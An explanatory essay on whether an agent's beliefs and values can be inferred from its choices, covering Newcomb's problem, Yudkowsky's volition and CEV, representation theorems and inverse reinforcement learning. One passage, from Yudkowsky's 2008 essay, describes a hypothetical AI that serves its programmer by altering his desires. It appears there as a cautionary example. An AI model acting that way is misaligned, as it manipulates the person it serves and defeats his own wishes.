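# Deriving an agent's volition from its behaviour: formal procedures and Newcomb-style decision theories

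## Volition, behaviour and the name "factorial decision theory"

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, given what they believe and want. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Most work in the field starts with an agent's beliefs and wants and works out which option it should take. The inverse problem is to observe what an agent does and infer what it wants, along with the rule it uses to choose acts based on those wants. Whether any formal procedure can do this is disputed. The problem also matters in practice, because anyone who hopes to act on another's behalf needs to find out what the other wants, which may differ from what the other asks for.

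It can be hard to tell what an agent wants from its behaviour alone. Suppose Mara has two closed boxes in front of her, one labelled "coffee" and the other "tea". She takes the one labelled "coffee", but it holds tea because a colleague switched the labels. An observer who looks only at what she took would conclude that she wanted tea, while one who assumes she trusted the label would conclude that she wanted coffee. She may also have known about the switch and wanted tea all along, or she may have grabbed the nearer box without reading the labels. Her action fits all of these explanations, although presumably only one is true.

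### Behaviour, belief and want

For this problem, an agent's behaviour is what it does, or would do, in each situation it could face, not only the acts someone witnessed. Mara's behaviour includes taking the "coffee" box today, as well as what she would have taken if the labels had been blank or if someone had warned her about the switch.

A policy formalises behaviour as a function from what an agent observes to what it does. According to *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, the leading textbooks on artificial intelligence describe artificial agents in much the same way, as computing a function from percepts (what the agent perceives) to actions. A thermostat's policy is short (heating on below 19 degrees, off otherwise), but Mara's is so long that no observer will ever see more than a few entries of it. A sceptical argument therefore shows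 more if it establishes that even her complete policy leaves her wants open, because then no amount of watching will help. If it establishes this only for a handful of observed choices, watching her for longer may be enough to settle what she wants.

A credence is the probability that an agent gives to a proposition. If Mara is 90% sure that the labels are right, her credence in "the box marked coffee holds coffee" is 0.9. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how much the agent wants it. Mara's might give 10 to coffee and 4 to tea. Utility in this sense need not be pleasure. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, treats the view that rational agents maximise their expected pleasure as a further thesis, a form of psychological hedonism. Someone can give a high utility to her grandchildren prospering long after her death, even though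 she will never experience it.

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For Mara, the box marked "coffee" has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, and the box marked "tea" has 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6, so she takes the "coffee" box. A different Mara, who assigns a utility of 10 to tea and 4 to coffee and is 90% sure that someone has switched the labels, would get the same two figures and take the same box.

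A decision procedure is the rule that turns credences and utilities into a choice. One rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility. A very cautious agent might instead take the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under the cautious rule, the first Mara has no reason to favour either box, because each might hold tea. So an observer who wants to infer her utilities from her choice has to assume something about her procedure as well as her credences.

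Volition is what an agent wants, which can differ from what it picks when its beliefs or reasoning are faulty. If Mara wanted coffee, her volition was to take the box marked "tea", even though she took the other one. This sense of the term comes from a discussion on the SL4 mailing list, where Yudkowsky (2003), in *Constructing volition*, defined a person's volition as "the decision you would make if you had perfect information" and gave a formula that replaces the person's own probabilities with the true frequencies. His later proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is about what existing people would want an advanced AI to do if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does, and had better knowledge and control of themselves (Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*).

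Both versions correct a person's beliefs while leaving her values alone, so they depend on knowing which parts of her are beliefs and which are values. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* raises the question of why human preferences should split in this way at all. The split feels obvious, and people tend to think that beliefs can be right or wrong to a greater degree than values can. That asymmetry is what justifies overruling a person's beliefs but deferring to her values. If an observer cannot tell the two apart, the instruction to correct only the beliefs has no definite meaning.

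### Newcomb's problem

The rule "maximise expected utility" has at least two readings, and the first difficulty is where the weights come from.

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in either case she would have more fun without studying, so she should not study. Her reasoning fails because studying changes her chances of passing. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives her a 90 per cent chance of passing if she studies and 20 per cent if she does not, with utilities of 1 for passing without fun, −8 for failing without fun, 5 for passing with fun and −2 for failing with fun. With each outcome weighted by its chance given the act, studying scores 0.1 and not studying scores −0.6. The weights have to depend on the act, but "depend" can mean that the act causes the outcome or only that it is evidence for the outcome.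 In this case, studying is both a cause of passing and evidence for it.

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in 1960 in which they differ, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast this choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. Her forecasts for earlier choosers were almost always correct. The agent knows all of this and wants only money.

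| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. One early formulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces to a 1972 letter by Robert Stalnaker, weights each possible state of the world by the probability that it would obtain if the agent performed the act. When the agent chooses, the million is already either in the box or not, and neither act can change that, so the weights are the same for both acts. The payoff in the lower row of the table is $1,000 higher than in the upper row in each column, so CDT recommends taking both boxes.

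Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected utility, weighting each state by the agent's credence in it conditional on the act. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has almost certainly foreseen the agent's choice, so the opaque box almost certainly contains the million if the agent one-boxes and is almost certainly empty if the agent two-boxes. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, which has a much higher expected utility.

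Evidential theorists argue from the results, since nearly everyone who took one box went home with $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who took two got $1,000. Their theory also doesn't need the notion of causation, which Bertrand Russell, among others, thought too muddled for serious use. Causal theorists reply that the one-boxers did not get rich by choosing well. People who fly business class are richer on average, but that is no reason to buy a business-class ticket as a way to become rich. The one-boxers who got $1,000,000 would have got $1,001,000 if they had taken both boxes.

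*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds an argument on the causal side. Suppose a trusted friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which option would leave the agent better off. She will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or holds a million, so the agent knows her advice before she gives it. This seems a strong argument against one-boxing, but after more than fifty years of debate there is still no consensus.

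The name "factorial decision theory" has no established definition. In current usage, FDT stands for functional decision theory, as it does in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026). Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses the output of its decision computation that would be best if every instance of the computation gave that output. The shared initials are no reason to treat the two names as synonyms.

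### The predictor as an observer

Newcomb's problem bears on volition because the predictor has to do much the same job as the observer in the office kitchen. She knows that the agent wants money, but she can't predict its choice from that alone. An agent who follows CDT takes two boxes, while one who wants money just as much but follows EDT takes one. She therefore has to find out which decision procedure the agent uses.

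A predictor could have a lifetime's record of an agent's everyday choices and still be unable to say what the agent will do in front of Newcomb's two boxes. In most ordinary choices, the act seems to be evidence only for the things it causes. The two theories then assign the same weights and recommend the same act. Mara, for example, learns nothing new about what is inside a box by reaching for it. In the textbook's version, the predictor is a demon who scanned the agent's brain the night before, so she has something other than past choices to work from. A questionnaire might be enough if people's stated opinions about the puzzle match what they do when they face it. But to be right about nearly everyone, including people who have never heard of the puzzle, the predictor would plausibly need a model of how each of them decides.

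An observer who is wrong about an agent's decision procedure can also be wrong about what the agent wants. The tobacco industry once suggested that smoking does not cause cancer and that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and the disease. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who believes this and gains one unit of utility from smoking, whether or not she gets cancer, while cancer costs her ten. She thinks cancer is 80 per cent likely if she smokes and 20 per cent likely if she does not, since smoking would be a sign of the gene. CDT recommends smoking, because it adds one unit either way. EDT gives smoking −7 and abstaining −2, so it recommends abstaining. An observer who knows her credences and sees her abstain has to conclude that she does not like smoking if he assumes she follows CDT, but if he assumes she follows EDT, he can allow that she likes smoking and abstains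 because smoking would be evidence that she will get cancer.

Newcomb's problem also poses a difficulty for the definition of volition. An agent who knew for certain what the opaque box held would take both boxes under either CDT or EDT, because the choice would no longer be evidence about the contents. EDT therefore has an odd consequence: if the demon threatened to reveal the contents, the agent should pay her £100,000 to keep quiet. Read literally, "the decision you would make if you had perfect information" is two-boxing, even for an agent who has thought the matter over and prefers to take one box. The definition alone does not settle whether this corrects a mistake in the agent or overrides the agent's own way of deciding.

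### Five positions

In 2003, Yudkowsky proposed that an agent's volition is the choice it would make if its beliefs were accurate. This definition does not specify how to determine that choice.

One answer is that consistent choices are enough. Representation theorems, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, show that if an agent's preferences among acts meet certain constraints, then some probability function and some utility function exist whose expected utilities agree with those preferences. One such constraint is transitivity, which requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Wei Dai, whose objection Yudkowsky was answering on the mailing list, argued instead that infinitely many pairs of probabilities and utilities produce the same behaviour in every possible situation, so no objective method can separate what a person values from what she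 believes.

Yudkowsky's main reply was to look at the machinery that produces people's choices instead of treating people as black boxes. June Ku develops a formal version of this position in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. Given a complete causal model of a brain, her procedure looks for a decision algorithm whose structure matches the brain's causal processes, and it reads beliefs and values off that algorithm. The remaining position is to infer a system's goals from the results it is unusually good at achieving, rather than from its machinery. Similarly, a spectator who knows nothing about chess might work out the object of the game by noticing which endings a strong player keeps reaching.

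## Volition as the choice an agent would make with accurate beliefs

Yudkowsky's 2003 definition came with a formula. Call an act a and a possible outcome x. U(x) is the agent's utility for the outcome, and P(x|a) is the probability that the agent gives to x if it does a. The agent decides by expected utility, which is the sum (Σ) of U(x)P(x|a) over all outcomes. To get its volition, Yudkowsky keeps U(x) but replaces P(x|a) with F(x|a), the objective frequency of x given a:

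- Decision: the act with the highest Σ U(x)P(x|a)
- Volition: the act with the highest Σ U(x)F(x|a)

He wrote only the products and left the sums implicit, and he offered the formula for volition as a first approximation.

He also described volition as the decision the agent would make with perfect information, which isn't quite the same as a decision based on frequencies. Suppose Mara can bet on a fair coin, winning £3 on heads and losing £1 on tails. The frequencies favour betting, because she would gain £1 per toss on average. But if this toss is going to land tails, perfect information favours refusing. F(x|a) therefore has no definite value until someone decides which facts to hold fixed, and Newcomb's problem raises the same difficulty. Frequencies among all past choosers favour one-boxing, while frequencies among only those whose opaque box had the same contents favour two-boxing.

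### One choice, two volitions

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates the idea with two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for A because he guesses that it is there, but it is in B. Yudkowsky gives no numbers, but suppose that Fred's credence in the diamond being in A is 0.7, and that his utility is 1 for the diamond and 0 for an empty box. By his own probabilities, the expected utility is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, so he picks A. If he knew where the diamond was, the expected utility would be 0 for A and 1 for B, so his volition is B.

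Yudkowsky lists several ways to explain what is wrong with just giving Fred box A. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will predictably look back and wish he had chosen B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond", and asked for A only because he thought it was that box. And he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. These usually go together, but if Fred buries box A unopened, he will never be disappointed and may never regret his choice, even though he still hasn't got what he wanted. The 2003 formula captures the last of these explanations, the choice Fred would have made if he had known the facts.

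Defining Fred's volition as the choice he would make with accurate beliefs doesn't determine how to help him. A friend who knows the diamond is in box B could advise Fred to switch from box A, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him learn from his mistake.

Greta is playing against her son and wants him to get the diamond, so she wants the empty box herself. Her credence that the diamond is in B is 0.7, so she picks A too.

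| | Fred wants the diamond | Greta wants the empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the diamond is in A | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Scores by own credences | A 0.7, B 0.3 | A 0.7, B 0.3 |
| Choice | A | A |
| Scores by the facts (diamond in B) | A 0, B 1 | A 1, B 0 |
| Volition | B | A |

An observer who knows only that someone picked box A and that the diamond is in box B can't tell which box to hand over. The formula takes U and P as separate inputs, but the choice is evidence only about how they combine.

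More observation would help distinguish Fred from Greta. If someone told both players where the diamond was, Fred would switch to B and Greta would stay with A. But Greta would still behave like Fred if she took every sign of a diamond in one box as a sign that it was in the other. A glimpse of the diamond in B would convince her it was in A, so she would choose B, wanting the empty box. Wherever the diamond was moved, she and Fred would make the same choice.

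### Wei Dai's doubt and Yudkowsky's replies

Wei Dai objects that infinitely many pairs of U and P produce the same behaviour, which amounts to claiming that agents like the stranger Greta always exist. This is a problem for the formula only if some of those pairs give different volitions.

Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't looked into the result and might have the mathematics wrong. He pointed out that some of the multiplicity is harmless. If Fred's utilities were 2 and 0 instead of 1 and 0, every total would double, but his choice and volition would stay the same. (Yudkowsky allowed any non-negative multiplier, but it must be above zero, since multiplying by zero would make Fred indifferent to everything.) He is right about rescaling, but Greta's utilities are the reverse of Fred's, and no positive multiplier turns one into the other.

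He also suspected that Wei Dai's result let the probabilities vary too freely. A rational agent's probabilities obey the probability calculus, while real people's follow looser psychological rules. For example, people sometimes judge "A and B" more likely than A alone, which violates the calculus, but psychologists can predict when most people will make this error. The calculus doesn't rule out Greta, because credences of 0.3 and 0.7 are as coherent as 0.7 and 0.3. The psychological rules do better against the stranger Greta, since people who glimpse a diamond in a box generally come to believe it is there. But an observer who uses those rules is relying on something other than her choices.

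Yudkowsky's main reply was to examine people's cognitive machinery and ask which parts work like utilities and which like probabilities. He expected the parts to overlap, and he thought cognitive psychology had already made some progress on the question.

Yudkowsky's example has two spinner wheels. Wheel A is one-tenth red and wheel B is nine-tenths red. A person can choose to get a chocolate ice cream if A shows red or a vanilla one if B shows red, and she picks chocolate on A. If she puts the chances at 0.1 and 0.9, and getting no ice cream is worth 0 to her, she must like chocolate more than nine times as much as vanilla. Or she might like vanilla twice as much as chocolate but mistakenly believe that A has a 0.5 chance of showing red and B only 0.2. Chocolate on A then scores 0.5 against 0.4 for vanilla on B. Her volition would be chocolate on A in the first case and vanilla on B in the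 second. Yudkowsky argued that most people would guess that she prefers chocolate, and that a look inside her head would find a likelihood for each wheel and an expected liking for each flavour.

The guess seems sensible, but it depends on knowing how people judge the chances of a wheel they can see. Wei Dai returned to the question in 2009 in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, and a comment there suggests why such guesses might work for humans. Evolution may have favoured people who started from similar probabilities and differed mainly in their utilities, because they could then share conclusions without sharing all the evidence. If this is true, it supports such guesses about people but not about an agent with a different history.

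Another commenter on the post said that how one divides preferences into beliefs and values doesn't matter much, because the division doesn't change behaviour. Wei Dai answered that it matters for coherent extrapolated volition, and that if it ought not to matter, this seems to be an argument against the proposal. He has a point, because two accounts of Fred can predict the same behaviour in every situation and still imply different answers about which box to give him.

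Even a complete map of an agent's neurons might not show whether its beliefs or its values have changed. The same discussion includes a dog that is jabbed with a hot poker whenever it barks, and so barks less. One commenter held that the dog's values are unchanged and that it has come to associate barking with pain. Another thought it more likely that the connections in the dog's brain that lead to barking have weakened, which is not clearly a change in either beliefs or values. Suppose the owner now throws the poker away. If the dog stays quiet because it believes that barking brings pain, its belief is out of date and its volition may well be to bark. If it has simply come to value barking less, it has no false belief to correct, and its volition is to stay quiet.

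### Knowing more, thinking faster and growing up

Fred needs only one more fact to choose the right box, but Yudkowsky's 2004 essay also considers what a person would want if he thought faster and were more the person he wished to be. A procedure that Yudkowsky calls a "dynamic" would work out Fred's volition by combining a readout of his brain, or an approximate model of his mind, with other knowledge. The essay doesn't specify this procedure. Yudkowsky jokes that calling something a volition-extrapolating dynamic doesn't make it one, since someone could give that name to a program that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

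Fred may not accept a new fact, so even extra knowledge, which looks like the easiest addition, takes more than swapping P for F. Yudkowsky imagines him refusing to consider that the diamond might be in B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet still being indignant when he finds A empty. The formula would return B, whereas the essay calls Fred's volition in this case muddled, its term for self-contradiction. Detecting the muddle requires a model of how Fred responds to evidence and to disappointment.

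To answer some questions, an agent would need to learn far more than a single fact. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and asks what he would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. Fred would need years of education, and different possible versions of him would probably reach different answers. Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread". Some of Fred's present wishes still apply. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips.

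Faster thought can change a choice without adding any facts. Someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, with another week of thinking, find an elegant method that uses three ropes and a teddy bear, and prefer it. His probabilities may have been accurate all along, because the better plan was not among the acts he was comparing. To work out what he would have come up with, the procedure has to model how he searches for plans. An ideal reasoner in his place might produce a plan that he would never have reached or liked.

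Growth also changes the utilities. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people. Inspecting Fred's mind shows that this is a rationalisation and that his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the killing from Fred's volition. The 2003 formula wouldn't obviously exclude it, because Fred need not be mistaken about what the killing would achieve. To exclude it, the procedure needs information about the motive behind Fred's decision, which of his wishes concern his own character, and how those wishes would develop. It also has to model the people around him, since Yudkowsky doesn't want it to extrapolate the person Fred would become alone in a padded cell.

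The further the procedure goes, the harder its result may be to explain to Fred as he is now. Yudkowsky calls this "distance". At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument. At a long distance, he would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping their friends should stay at short distances, because they extrapolate badly and are too ready to interfere in other people's lives for those people's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. This limit is sensible for friends, but it leaves open whether the distant result is what Fred really wants.

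### Wants that change with knowledge

When Fred learns where the diamond is, his wish for box A should disappear, but his wish for the diamond should remain. *Bounded Rationality*, a textbook chapter, describes a model that can represent this difference. An agent's utilities in the model depend jointly on its credences and on its "intrinsic utilities", roughly how much it wants things for their own sake. The U in Yudkowsky's formula has to be intrinsic, because if Fred's utility attached directly to getting box A, no correction of his probabilities would make him choose box B. The same problem can arise with the diamond. If Fred wants it only in order to sell it, and nobody is buying, then "the diamond" also misdescribes what he wants.

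Information can also change what someone wants for its own sake. A woman who has never taken heroin may have no wish to. Taking it would teach her what it is like and also make her crave it. If perfect information includes knowing what heroin is like, the perfectly informed version of her might choose heroin, and few people would call that choice her volition.

*Morality as Fixed Computation* (Yudkowsky, 2008) addresses a closely related problem while discussing the meaning of "should". The philosopher Toby Ord had summarised Yudkowsky's position as the view that "I should do X" means "I would attempt X if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky rejected this summary and gave the example of an AI built to do what its programmer wants. The AI assigns a utility of 20 to a world in which the programmer weakly wants X and has 20 units of it, and 60 to a world in which he strongly wants Y and has 30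 units of it. If X is scarce and Y is easy to make, as iron atoms are, the AI does best by altering the programmer so that he wants Y.

Yudkowsky compared this with two calculators. One calculates 2 + 3 and is wrong if it displays anything but 5. The other calculates what it will itself display when someone enters 2 + 3, so any answer it gives is correct. He wanted "should" to work like the first. Defining volition as whatever the informed person would choose risks making it work like the second, because if informing her also changes her utilities, whatever she then chooses counts as what she wanted.

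The obvious repair, holding her present utilities fixed, deals with heroin but also seems to rule out the growth that led Fred to give up killing Steve. In 2008, Yudkowsky took a position in between. He held that arguments can change even a person's most basic values, but that the changes have to grow out of a particular starting point. In the comments, Ord asked where that starting point comes from. If a person's preferences change later, did she mean something different by "should" before the change, or was she wrong at one of the two times? And does it matter if the change came only from better information?

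The 2004 essay gives a partial answer by requiring that a person's volition be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The procedure first checks whether Fred wants a given desire to count, and then works out what he would want. The woman who has never taken heroin can say that a future craving should not count. But the present Fred may know too little to judge which desires should count, and a better-informed Fred exists only as a product of the procedure whose rules are in question. Yudkowsky accepted that the process can't start from nothing and that its designers would have to supply a satisfactory first version. The result therefore depends partly on the designers' choice of that version.

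### People without a stable utility function

The formula also assumes that there is a U to hold fixed. In the same 2003 message, Yudkowsky said that humans aren't consistent enough to have a utility function in the strict sense. The psychological evidence supports this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, expected utility theory makes faulty predictions about people's decisions in many real situations. Taken literally, then, the formula gives a volition only to idealised agents, which is presumably one reason he called it a first approximation.

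In *Collective Volition*, a message to the same mailing list, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a more general question. An observer should treat a human as a process that outputs decisions and ask what she would decide, instead of what she would want. This question can have an answer even when no utility function fits her decisions, but Yudkowsky wasn't sure how to define the approach formally. The approach also doesn't separate U from P, so the observer no longer knows what to correct and what to leave alone. He has to supply the decision process with facts and see what it outputs, and for an inconsistent person the output may depend on the order or wording of the facts.

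Some inconsistencies might remain however much information a person has. In a 2003 mailing-list message, *Why Does Self-Discovery Require a Journey?*, the economist Robin Hanson observed that a person may buy foreign products as a shopper but want to ban them as a voter. He doubted that ignorance explains all of this, since people's political selves seem to have different preferences from their everyday selves. If he is right, correcting such a person's beliefs about trade could leave her with one volition as a shopper and another as a voter, and neither is obviously the real one.

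Correcting someone's reasoning may also remove something she values. In October 2004, a contributor to the SL4 list argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that the human sense of a unified self is a by-product of biases and mental blocks that perfect reasoners lack. The contributor warned readers not to be too quick to remove these and extrapolate from what remains.

In an online discussion under a comment by Loynd, one participant raised the extreme case of Time Cube's creator, whose website was devoted to the claim that each day is really four simultaneous days. The participant thought that probably not much of him would be left without his false beliefs, because his values are so tangled up with his delusions that no single way of extrapolating him would count as correct. Another participant objected that this was a common-sense prediction about the output of a process that nobody yet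 has the concepts to specify. That is a fair objection to confident pessimism, but it applies equally to confidence that the process would return a single answer.

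## The case that consistent choices reveal beliefs and values

Fred and Greta both pick box A. Fred wants the diamond and thinks it is in A, while Greta wants the empty box and thinks the diamond is in B. An observer could tell them apart by offering each a choice between two tickets, one that pays for a dinner if the diamond is in A and one that pays for the same dinner if it is in B. If both would like the dinner, Fred takes the first ticket and Greta takes the second. The observer then knows where each thinks the diamond is, and can work out from their choice of box which of them wants it.

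The strongest case for deriving wants from choices generalises this trick and directly answers Wei Dai's objection. Suppose an agent's preferences are consistent and the observer knows her preferences among all possible bets. Defenders of this position hold that only one set of credences then fits those preferences, and that the utilities that fit differ only in their unit and zero point.

### Representation theorems

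The axioms of a representation theorem are conditions on an agent's preferences, such as transitivity. The theorem shows that if an agent meets these conditions, some credences and utilities fit her preferences. Most such theorems also specify how far those credences and utilities could vary without changing any of her preferences. This is called the uniqueness part, and it is the part that matters for Wei Dai's objection.

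John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem of this kind in the 1940s for lotteries whose odds the agent knows. She must be able to compare any two lotteries, and her preferences must be transitive. If she ranks A above B and B above C, some lottery between A and C must be as good to her as B. Swapping one prize in a lottery for another she likes equally must not change how much she likes the lottery. Her preferences then fix a utility function up to a choice of unit and zero point, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different units and zero points.

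In most real choices, the agent isn't told the odds. In a 1926 essay, Frank Ramsey proposed a way to measure her beliefs and values without them. The observer first looks for a proposition that the agent doesn't care about in itself, and offers her one prize if it is true and another if it is false. If she values the prizes unequally but doesn't mind which goes with which outcome, her credence in the proposition must be one half. The observer can then use bets on that proposition to measure her utilities, and use those utilities to measure her other credences. Leonard Savage gave a full set of axioms for choice under uncertainty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Preferences that satisfy them determine exactly one probability function, and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of unit and zero point.

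Defenders of the axioms usually argue that breaking them leaves an agent worse off. A textbook chapter, *Decision Theory*, describes a student who prefers eating out to cooking, eating at a friend's to eating out, and his own cooking to his friend's. He starts making dinner, decides to order a takeaway, sets off for his friend's instead, and turns back halfway to cook. Each change of plan follows his preferences, but he ends up where he started, having wasted the evening. Someone who charged him a little for each switch could eventually take all his money. This is a good argument for transitivity, but a weaker one for requiring an agent to be able to compare every pair of options, since she may never have thought about some of them.

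### Measuring credences and utilities

One choice usually gives an observer only a rough bound on an agent's beliefs or values. *Decision Theory* describes someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her utilities are 0 for having it in the rain, −1 for carrying it on a dry day, −10 for getting wet, and 0 for a dry day without it. Her credence in rain is 0.3, so taking it has an expected utility of −0.7 and leaving it has an expected utility of −3. An observer who knew her utilities and saw her take the umbrella could infer only that her credence in rain was at least 1/11. He could work out her exact credence if he found two options between which she was indifferent.

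Suppose an observer wants to measure how much Mara would like each of three outcomes this evening: a good dinner, a cinema ticket or nothing. She likes dinner best and getting nothing least, so he sets their utilities at 1 and 0, which only fixes the unit and the zero point.

He then offers her a choice between the cinema ticket and a lottery with some chance of dinner. She takes the ticket when the chance is 0.5 and the lottery when it is 0.7, and at 0.6 she doesn't mind which she gets. The lottery's expected utility at that point is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the cinema ticket has a utility of 0.6.

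To measure an agent's credence in rain, an observer offers her a choice between a dinner she gets only if it rains and a lottery for the same dinner with known odds. She is indifferent between them when the lottery gives her a 0.3 chance of winning. If dinner has utility 1 and no dinner has utility 0, the rain bet's expected utility is P(rain) and the lottery's is 0.3. Her indifference means the two are equal, so P(rain) = 0.3.

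He can also use these answers to predict choices that he hasn't yet offered her. A ticket for the cinema if it rains and for dinner if it stays dry should score 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.88, so Mara should be indifferent between that ticket and a 0.88 chance of dinner. If she isn't, something in the account is wrong. The best feature of the method is that a few measurements give the observer testable predictions about endless other bets.

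### A prize that is worth the same in every state

When the observer inferred Mara's credence in rain, he assumed that a dinner is worth as much to her on a wet evening as on a dry one. Suppose instead that she enjoys everything less when it rains. Her actual credence in rain is 0.6, and a dinner is worth 0.5 to her if it rains and 1.75 if it stays dry.

| | Same worth in any weather | Worth depends on the weather |
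|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Worth of dinner in rain | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worth of dinner in dry weather | 1 | 1.75 |
| Score of "dinner if it rains" | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Score of "dinner if it stays dry" | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Her choices depend only on the products in the last two rows, which are the same on both accounts. If her liking for the cinema varies with the weather in the same proportions, it is worth 0.3 in rain and 1.05 in dry weather. The mixed ticket then scores 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1.75 = 0.88, as before. So the observer can't tell which account is true from his successful prediction, or from any other bet on the weather with these prizes.

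The economist Robert Aumann raised this problem with Savage in a 1971 letter, with the example of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. If she dies, he will enjoy little that money can buy, so his bets on her survival partly reflect how he would feel without her. Savage's uniqueness result holds only among accounts that give each outcome the same utility in every state. Describing outcomes more finely, so that "dinner on a wet evening" and "dinner on a dry evening" are different prizes, would undermine the elicitation, because it relied on offering the same prize in both kinds of weather and nobody can give Mara a wet-evening dinner on a dry evening.

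Richard Jeffrey's framework, a standard formal version of evidential decision theory, avoids this assumption but yields a weaker uniqueness result. Agents rank propositions by how welcome it would be to learn that each is true. Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms and the theorem. Suppose Mara's credence in rain is 0.5, and she values news of rain at 1, news of a dry evening at −1, and no news at 0. Another account gives her a credence of 0.75 and values of 1, −3 and 0. On both accounts, the weighted average of the values for rain and a dry evening is 0, and she ranks rain first, no news second and a dry evening last.

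The same is true when there are more than two kinds of weather. If every proposition has a value above −2, one can replace P(X) with P(X)(1 + V(X)/2) and V(X) with 1.5V(X)/(1 + V(X)/2) for every proposition X without changing the ranking of any two propositions. So even her complete ranking doesn't determine her credences, unless her utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

In *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1986) proves a stronger result for causal decision theory using a further kind of preference. His agent can rank options under a supposition, and can compare an option under one supposition with an option under another. For instance, she may like swimming this afternoon less if she supposes that it rains here, but no less if she supposes that it snows in Tibet. If her preferences satisfy eleven axioms, they fix her credences exactly and her utilities up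 to the choice of unit and zero point.

In Mara's case, the extra preferences determine her credence in rain. If a dinner is worth 0.5 to her supposing it rains, 1.75 supposing it stays dry and 1 with no supposition, her credence must be (1.75 − 1)/(1.75 − 0.5) = 0.6. To put utilities under different suppositions on one scale, Armendt needs a strong axiom, which requires that for any two incompatible suppositions, the agent would like something better under the first than under the second, and something else better under the second than under the first. Some lottery between these two things is then equally good to her under both suppositions, so it can be used to match the two scales. Without this axiom, the credences and utilities may not be unique.

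But it is unclear what Mara would have to do to show that she prefers a dinner on the supposition that it stays dry. Armendt treats preferences as dispositions that an agent would display when offered the relevant choices. If someone could offer Mara a choice between a wet evening with dinner and a dry evening with dinner, her choice would show which combination she prefers. Armendt distinguishes this from valuing one part of a combination on the supposition of the other. A person may value medical insurance highly on the supposition that she is in hospital, and value being in hospital much less on the supposition that she has insurance, although the combination is the same. The observer could ask Mara what she prefers, but then he would be relying on her own account and not only on her choices.

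### Inverse reinforcement learning

Observers usually see people take one action after another, often for the sake of something later, rather than choose among a neat series of bets. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell addressed this version of the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ordinary reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that yields as much reward as possible, given a reward function that assigns a number to each step an agent can take. Inverse reinforcement learning is the search for the reward function behind a given policy, which is assumed to be optimal or nearly so.

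The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action a in a state s and moves to a state s' with a probability that depends only on s and a. She receives a reward R(s, a, s'). A reward that comes t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and she tries to maximise the expected total of these discounted rewards. The observer normally knows the transition probabilities and assumes that she knows them too. This removes half of the problem, because he does not have to infer her credences.

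Even so, the reward function isn't unique. If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so an observer can always explain behaviour by supposing that the agent wants nothing. Less trivial reward functions can also fit the same behaviour. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed that one can give each state any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each step without changing which policies are optimal. This is called potential shaping.

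The proof takes one line. Over a whole route, the additions come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every route from the same starting point therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best route does not change.

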